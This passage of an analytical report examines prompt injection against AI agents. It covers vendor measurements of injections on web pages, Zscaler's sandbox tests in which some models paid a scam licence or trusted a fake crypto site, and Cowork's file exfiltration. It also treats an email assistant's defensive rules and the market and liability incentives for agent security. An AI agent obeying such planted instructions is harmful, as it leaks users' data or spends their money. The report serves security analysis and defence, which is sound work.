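| Unit 42 | 12 cases, plus the share with each purpose | Its own monitoring data, total not given | None confirmed against ad-checking agents |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns covering 11 sites | Malicious sites it had identified | Only in its own test environment |
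| Check Point Research | Long prompts that its detectors flagged | Its own monitoring data | Not measured |

Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against these attacks, as do Zscaler and Check Point. All three gain if customers think the threat is large. Google has conflicting interests because it sells both AI agents and security products.

Injections on web pages are hard even to count. When Google searched for typical phrases, it mostly found research papers and articles about prompt injection. It then had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the remaining injections were fairly harmless. Some site owners had planted pranks, some wanted AI assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but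 most of these looked like experiments, and Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media and could not include private email, the route that EchoLeak used.

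Unit 42's conclusion in March 2026 was more alarming: attackers were "actively" weaponising the technique. Its leading example was a page selling military-style glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Its builder plainly meant to deceive a real system, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an AI ad reviewer.

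The most common purpose in Unit 42's data was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Data destruction accounted for 14.2% and getting past content moderation for 9.5%. These shares are very close to six, three and two cases out of 21, so the sample could be that small, but the percentages alone can't confirm its size. Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted because it could see little of what succeeded, so it classed an instruction to delete a database as critical. Google considered the crude deletion attempts it found unlikely to work.

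Zscaler also tested whether the sites it had found could deceive agents. In one campaign, a site posed as software documentation and told visiting agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler tried an agent with 26 models, giving it browsing and payment tools with no spending limit, but no real money was at risk. Four of the models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it was supplied with other web sources but without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. A user could therefore reduce the risk by giving an agent the correct address.

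Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", although it measured them in a sandbox. The payment scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reported that the payments did not match the small sum the site requested. They may have come from an earlier scam. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent made it. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspected that the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a successful attack would be easy for the victim to overlook.

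Check Point reported the fastest growth. Its detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of what it observed, while the rate for short ones barely changed. The firm considers this consistent with a rise in indirect injection, because web pages and documents make prompts longer. But long documents also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and Google's experience suggests that many suspicious phrases are innocent. Check Point's figure is a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure successful attacks or confirmed indirect ones.

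The firms' findings also overlap. A fake running blog that tries to make agents buy shoes appears in both Unit 42's March list and Zscaler's July list, so adding the two lists together would count it twice.

### Exposure reported as harm

An incident database run by the OECD reports Zscaler's sandbox results as actual losses. The database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a summary written by AI, states that the two campaigns resulted "in financial losses", although Zscaler had confirmed none. The OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher counting incidents in the database would still record this one as harm.

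According to Tech Times, an assessment called the AI Risk Quadrant scored 100 AI agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do and what controls they had. It classed 11% of them as highly exposed but strongly defended. The Tech Times headline presented this as only 11% being able to survive a single hostile document.

That rating covers the agents' design, and the article describes no experiment in which they read a hostile document. The remaining 89% is not a failure rate, because an agent that gives attackers few ways to reach it would fall outside the 11% and might still be safe. A highly rated agent could also still follow instructions in a malicious email. The assessment does support the conclusion that coding agents and agents that operate a computer tend to combine the most exposure with the weakest defences.

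### Six thousand failed attempts

In a public challenge, all 6,000 attempts to attack an email assistant failed. This is the best evidence that a deployed agent can resist attacks from strangers. Fernando Irarrázaval set up the assistant using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The challenge cost $500 in model use, and Google suspended the assistant's account because it received so many emails.

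The system prompt helped by telling the assistant never to reveal credentials, alter its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. Most of these rules would suit any email assistant, but the result reflects both the model and the prompt. A business whose agent must run commands or send files at a correspondent's request could not use the same list.

In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) found the result surprising but said it matched what he had been seeing himself. He still advised against deploying agents if an injection could make them do irreversible damage.

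Dziemian and colleagues' competition gives some reason for that caution. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5, a slightly older model. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. The newer model, the different setup or both may explain the difference. The competition let participants see the whole conversation and covered dozens of scenarios, whereas Irarrázaval's challenge tested one assistant with explicit rules.

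A challenge of this kind also doesn't measure usefulness, unless the organiser mixes ordinary requests with the attacks and counts how many the assistant handles correctly. Still, 6,000 failed attempts are hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who can send an email can take over any agent.

### Why the rate of harm is unknown

To estimate how often injections harm users, researchers would need to know how often agents encounter them, how often agents obey them and what victims lose. Web scans give a rough estimate of how often agents encounter injections. Check Point cites a study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. Most were in parts of the page that human visitors never see.

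If agents read a billion pages a day, chosen at random from that sample, they would encounter about 12,800 injections. Obeying 1% of them would result in about 128 hijackings a day, and obeying 0.01% would result in about one. The published observations don't rule out either figure. Many of the hijackings would be harmless, since some of the injections are pranks or marketing.

Agents do not choose pages at random. The scammers that Zscaler studied filled their sites with search terms to attract agents looking for help with a particular problem. Web scans also cannot reach private emails and company documents, where the most valuable attacks may arrive.

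Researchers can test whether agents obey injected instructions by planting harmless ones. In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) hid text on some personal web pages asking visiting agents to contact a particular address and give their names. A contact counted as full confirmation only if the visitor supplied both a name and the code for the prompt it had read. In 11 days the log recorded 59 requests, including 11 from testing and setup. That is too few to estimate a rate for the whole web, but unlike a scan of web pages, the method measures what agents do.

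Losses are the hardest to count, because victims may never notice them. An email stays in the inbox after an attacker copies it, and a $3 licence fee looks like a normal expense. The company's logs may show only that the user's own agent, logged in as the user, did something it had permission to do. Investigators can trace the action to an injection only if someone has kept the text the agent read, and that text may contain private messages the company would rather delete. Companies that do find an attack may prefer not to publicise it.

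Public vulnerability lists do not fill this gap, because they include flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and they are incomplete. The Hacker News found no entry in the main public catalogue for either of Manifold's findings.

Useful incident reports would record what the agent read, what it did without authorisation and what the victim lost. They would name the product version and the model that was answering, and say whether the user had turned approvals off. They would also state whether the model obeyed hostile text or ordinary software failed, since EchoLeak and the fake click in Claude for Chrome need different remedies. They would list sandbox tests, live attempts and confirmed losses separately, so that people summarising the reports would not confuse them. A shared identifier for each campaign would stop two firms from counting the same website twice.

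Reports of known incidents would still miss the attacks that nobody noticed. Providers could look for these by having auditors examine a random sample of agent sessions, including the text the agent had read, with the users' consent. If the auditors checked 300,000 sessions and found no hijackings, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, provided that they could recognise a hijacking. Providers could test that by adding known attacks to the sample. They would also have to publish the total number of sessions, because ten hijackings in a thousand sessions would call for very different decisions from ten in a billion.

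## Whether the market rewards secure models

Providers have little commercial reason to publish how often attackers hijack their agents unless a low number wins them customers. Optimists who expect the market to reward secure models assume that it does. For competition to improve security, buyers must be able to compare products, sellers must lose money when a product fails, and unhappy customers must be able to leave.

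Switching to a more secure model may cost a company more than it saves. Suppose a company's agent handles a million tasks a year, one task in a thousand contains an injection, and each successful injection costs $500. Switching from a model that fails on 4% of these injections to one that fails on 1% prevents 30 successful injections and saves $15,000 a year. If rewriting the prompts and retesting the agent costs $50,000, the company needs more than three years to recover the expense, and few models stay current that long. If other people bear four fifths of the losses, the company saves only $3,000 a year. Cloud services that offer several providers' models through one interface make switching cheaper, but the company still has to retest.

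### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can drive out good products when buyers can't recognise them. His example was second-hand cars, which Americans call lemons when they are bad.

The same could happen to email agents. Suppose half of those on sale resist injection well and half resist it badly. A business would pay $40 a month for a good agent, which costs $35 to provide, and $20 for a bad one, which costs $15. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $30. At that price the makers of good agents lose $5 a month on each customer, so they withdraw or cut their spending on security. Buyers learn to expect bad agents, so they will pay only $20.

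*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the argument to agents that hire other agents. For example, a planning agent reviewing a contract might find, in a registry, a second agent that advertises summaries of indemnification clauses (the clauses that settle who covers whose losses). The second agent writes fluent legal prose but runs on a cheap model that does not reliably track which party owes what. Economists have proposed remedies for this kind of market: sellers can signal quality by doing something a bad seller could not afford, buyers can test products, and reputations can build up over repeated sales. The paper finds none of these in current agent protocols.

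Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are better off, because they can test the models and the providers have reputations to protect. But a test means little unless the attacker adapts to the defences, and most buyers lack the skills to run that kind of test. Hijackings that nobody notices also don't damage a provider's reputation.

A credence good is one whose quality customers cannot judge even after paying, as with many car repairs. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated markets for such services, with language models as both customers and experts. In one-off dealings, no trade succeeded unless the experts were liable for cheating. The customer models usually identified the experts' incentive to cheat and avoided the risk. Without liability, human markets worked much better than the simulated ones. The result is a warning for agents that buy from strangers,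 but it applies less well to a company that renews a contract with the same provider every year.

Even partial disclosure can help. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality. They used AI too much when bad systems were common and too little when bad systems were rare. Partial disclosure helped them avoid the bad systems and markedly improved the outcome.

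A provider's strongest model is not necessarily its most secure. TechRepublic reported in August that indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three related models, compared with 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The differences are small, but without published attack success rates, a buyer might assume that Sol was the safest of the three.

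### When other people bear the losses

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses when they fail. In disputes over cash machine transactions, American banks had to refund the customer unless they could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively.

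If an attacker hijacks an accountant's email-reading agent and obtains the clients' tax records, the clients risk identity theft, although they did not choose the agent and may not know it exists. The accountant may lose some clients if they find out. The company that trained the model might lose one subscription, yet only that company can retrain the model.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about how much checking companies do before and after they deploy agents. In a simplified version, let κ(*v*) be the cost of an amount of checking *v*, let each extra unit of checking prevent damage worth *B*, and let ϑ be the share of the damage that the company itself pays for. Society benefits from more checking until its marginal cost κ′(*v*) reaches *B*, but the company stops when

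κ′(*v*) = ϑ*B*

Because each unit of checking costs more than the last, a company that pays for only part of the damage (ϑ below 1) always does too little checking. If the marginal cost rises in a straight line from zero, a company that pays for a fifth of the damage does a fifth of the checking it should. The paper predicts that this will produce a lemons market for agents' work. A company that does little checking also has little reliable information to give its customers, so Akerlof's problem and Anderson's reinforce each other.

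Anderson also thought it rational for software companies to ship early and fix security later, because the first company to attract enough users and developers may keep the market. Agent providers have the same incentive if customers build their work around whichever agent is released first.

### Disclosure as a test case

If buyers reward security, providers should compete to publish evidence of it. Two of them published much more during 2026. In February, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates by type of product, by number of attempts, and with safeguards on and off. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card at that time gave benchmark scores without those breakdowns. Google's card for Gemini 3 described "increased resistance to prompt injections" but gave no absolute rate.

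Anthropic's numbers were poor marketing for its agents. Its coding agent withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained environment, but the attacker's success rate against an agent using a graphical interface reached 57.1% within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on.

OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to its GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. A month later, its GPT-6 Astra card included the Gray Swan results, with success rates for one, ten and fifteen attempts.

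Competition could produce this sequence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how disclosure can spread without a law. The best seller publishes its quality, and buyers assume that the silent sellers are worse than average. This gives the next best seller a reason to publish too, and so on down the ranking. OpenAI's decision fits this theory fairly well. It published a rate of 8.5% although Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 1.0%, which makes commercial sense if buyers would have assumed something worse had it published nothing.

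The timing suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's Gray Swan results came out two days after Anthropic's, which left little time for a considered response to a rival. Gray Swan had a benchmark ready, and both companies used it. OpenAI's August figures likewise followed from its work on GPT-Red, since a company that trains an automated attacker can produce such figures with little extra work.

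In January, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, requested information on securing agents and warned that hijacking could reduce consumer confidence and slow adoption. The request does not oblige companies to publish anything, but it indicates what a regulator may ask for next. VentureBeat also wrote that procurement teams were starting to ask for figures on agent security. That would be direct evidence of market pressure, but VentureBeat named no buyer and did not estimate how many were asking. A vendor losing a large contract to a competitor because of its attack success rate would be much better evidence.

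Both companies have also stopped publishing some measures. Anthropic stopped reporting its rate for direct injection in February because it considered indirect injection the greater threat to businesses, and OpenAI retired two tests that recent models nearly always passed. The reasons are sensible, but buyers can no longer compare new models with earlier ones on those measures.

Some companies still do not publish their own rates. In the September comparison, the rates for Gemini 3.7 Flash and most other rival models came from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. If buyers penalised companies for not disclosing, as the theory requires, those companies would have quickly published their own figures.

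Government buyers could demand comparable reports, but someone has to define them first. In a June critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the proposed transparency reports, outside audits and conditions for government purchases depended on methods that do not yet exist. The White House has moved ahead with outside audits. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors hired by the companies they check will also have Anderson's problem, unless they lose something when they miss a flaw.

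### Commercial pressure to take risks

Customers pay for what an agent can do, and an agent can do more when it has more access and fewer interruptions. Schneier told VentureBeat that companies face a "security trilemma" in which they can optimise for speed, intelligence or security, but not all three.

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, in January. Within days, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted document could make it send confidential files to an attacker without the user approving anything. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, and the data left that way. Anthropic had told users to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison thought was unfair to ask of non-programmers. The advice also shifts responsibility from Anthropic, which designed the sandbox, to its customers.

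OpenAI also quickly expanded what its agents do. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, it added an appendix to the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents "built to handle everything". An agent that runs all day will read a lot of text from outsiders while its user is doing something else.

Pressure to reduce approval prompts grows as models improve. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions could lead to accidents, such as an unauthorised purchase. It then gave the agents a policy on when to ask the user first. The table shows how often each model caused an unwanted outcome.

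| Model | Without the approval policy | With the approval policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented more than half of the accidents for the older models but only about one in eight for Astra. These scenarios tested the agent's judgement in confusing situations. They did not measure how well the prompts protect against injections, and a prompt may still stop one that the model has failed to recognise. A product manager might reasonably decide from Astra's result that the prompts are no longer worth the annoyance, and removing them would give up that protection.

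Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at "significant compute cost", which is some evidence that a company will pay for protection its customers can't see. But OpenAI introduced the monitoring to catch misaligned behaviour by the model itself, in a release where Astra's hacking ability was the main concern. The monitoring is little evidence about whether customers will pay for resistance to injection, since they notice its false alarms more than the attacks it stops.

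### Contracts, insurance and bounties

Standard contracts leave most of the loss with customers. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for consumers outside Europe limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore claim at most $240, even if an agent had emptied their bank account. Large companies can negotiate better terms, but a small firm that builds a product on a model usually cannot. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others.

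A customer who can't recover a loss from the provider may turn to an insurer. Insurers could improve security by charging less for safer agents. According to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, they already look at whether an agent has only the access it needs, whether something checks its high-impact actions, and whether the company using it can see what it does. A customer can answer those questions without relying on the provider's attack success rate.

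It's less clear whether an insurance policy would pay out after a prompt injection. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based on what insurers say publicly. Cyber policies often cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, but Leung and colleagues consider it unsettled whether prompt injection qualifies. A hijacked agent uses access its owner gave it. The insurer Chubb advises brokers to ask whether a client's cyber policy responds to prompt injection, and whether an exclusion for authorised instructions could block a claim.

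In January 2026, American insurers also gained three standard exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These apply to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Carrier Management, 2026), so the wording of a cyber policy matters more for a stolen inbox. In July nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the exclusions. The insurer Berkley has written a much broader one for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. In *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, the law firm Fenwick says cyber policies are the most stable source of cover for now, but warns that insurers may narrow definitions without adding an obvious AI exclusion. A customer might discover the gap only after making a claim.

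Insurers have good reasons to be cautious, including the chance of many claims at once. Leung and colleagues argue that agents with Willison's lethal trifecta need controls before they need coverage. An insurer improves security when it refuses to cover an agent until the owner removes one of the three ingredients. If it simply excludes AI, the customer bears the loss and the agent stays as it was.

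Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, and a generous one could signal that a product is secure, because a provider with an insecure product could not afford to match it. At $20,000 for each working injection, 200 valid reports would cost a company $4 million, while ten would cost $200,000. The signal depends on what the bounty covers. OpenAI's first public programme, in April 2023, excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of a model's responses. Google's AI programme of October 2025 offered up to $20,000 before bonuses and covered injections that made a product take harmful actions on a victim's account. A company can still decline to pay by ruling that it already knew about a flaw, so the number of rejected reports matters as well as the size of the reward.

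### How earlier flaws declined

Jeff Forristal, a security researcher, publicly described SQL injection in December 1998. Parameterised queries were a simple remedy, but each programmer had to choose to use them. From the mid-2000s, popular web frameworks began using them by default, and the payment card industry's security standard required businesses handling card data to guard against injection. Regulators acted later, and in 2016 Britain's Information Commissioner fined the telecoms company TalkTalk £400,000 after attackers used SQL injection to take the details of about 157,000 customers. As late as 2023, criminals used an SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organisations.

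Browser security is a better example for the optimists. In the early 2000s Internet Explorer had almost the whole market, and Microsoft let it stagnate. Mozilla released Firefox in 2004, and Google launched Chrome in 2008 with a sandbox around web pages and automatic updates. Users could switch browsers in minutes for free. Few could have compared two sandboxes, but they did not need to, because Chrome protected them by default. Google also had its own reason to pay for that protection, since it earned more when people used the web more.

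Memory safety took the longest to improve. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write outside the memory meant for them, which lets attackers take control. The Morris worm exploited such a flaw in 1988, and in 2019 Microsoft still traced about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year to memory errors. Languages that prevent these errors without slowing programs down, such as Rust, then gave large companies a practical alternative. Google reported that the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in safer languages. In 2022, after the big technology companies had started to switch, American security agencies began urging other companies to do the same.

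Buyers and regulators were most useful against SQL injection once there was a specific fix they could ask for by name. A bank can require its supplier to use parameterised queries and check the code. For prompt injection, the bank can ask for a low attack success rate, which is harder to verify, or for controls such as CaMeL, which may stop the agent from doing its job. Because providers can update every copy of a model at once, customers will not need 25 years to install a fix when one exists.

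### Making providers pay

Governments can make providers bear more of the losses. Liability does this after harm occurs, whereas safety regulation sets requirements in advance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) takes this distinction from the economics of information security and applies it to AI.

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the US SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. The bill would require incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). States could set stricter rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that most of its measures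 would not take effect for 18 months. By 4 December it was a discussion draft that Congress had not formally considered.

The accountant's clients are third parties, so the draft might let them recover their losses from the model's developer. The accountant is a customer and might not be able to. The developer could argue that the attacker intended the theft, or that the accountant gave the agent needless access to tax records. The final wording would have to specify whether a hijacked agent's act counts as an unintended action by the model. If it does, the developer is liable for more of the damage and has more reason to train a more robust model.

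If developers had to pay for all the harm, their customers would have little reason to limit an agent's access. The institute's product-liability bill would therefore divide responsibility according to each party's contribution to the harm. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would place a duty of care on both AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

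Other proposals would make it easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI and, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Under that bill, a court would probably not enforce a $240 liability cap against a serious claim. The claim would still be hard to prove without a record of what the agent had read.

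Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had backed Illinois bill SB 3444, which would protect developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Most injections would cause far smaller losses, so the bill would barely affect them. But it shows how a company could benefit from publishing a report even if no customers read it.

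The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, leaving gaps that have prompted renewed calls for legislation. Jahangir (2026) discusses these with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and its rules cover new products from 9 December 2026. It compensates consumers for destroyed or corrupted data, but an attacker who copies an inbox leaves the data intact.

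### Signs that the market is working

If security has become a selling point, some provider should find it profitable to cover losses that customers now bear under their contracts. It might promise to repay money stolen through an injection if the customer used a stated configuration. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that companies will compete by selling an "indemnified outcome", where the seller pays if the agent gets the job wrong. A provider that privately expected thousands of hijackings could not afford to make that offer.

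How providers report bad results is also evidence of whether the market rewards security. If a new attacker succeeds ten times as often as the old one, a provider in a healthy market would publish both rates, keep running the old test and report results for its cheaper models too. If providers instead drop a test whenever the results become awkward, or report only on their best model, buyers have reason to suspect that competition has improved providers' publicity more than their models' security.

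Insurers have their own money at stake, so their prices may eventually be a more reliable guide to security than system cards. If insurers stop covering agents while providers' scores keep improving, they probably don't believe the scores. Once insurers have paid enough claims, they could compare losses among customers with similar agents and data access. Customers whose provider reports a 1% attack success rate should lose less than those whose provider reports 8.5%. If they lose just as much, the market is rewarding scores that don't reflect how safe customers are.
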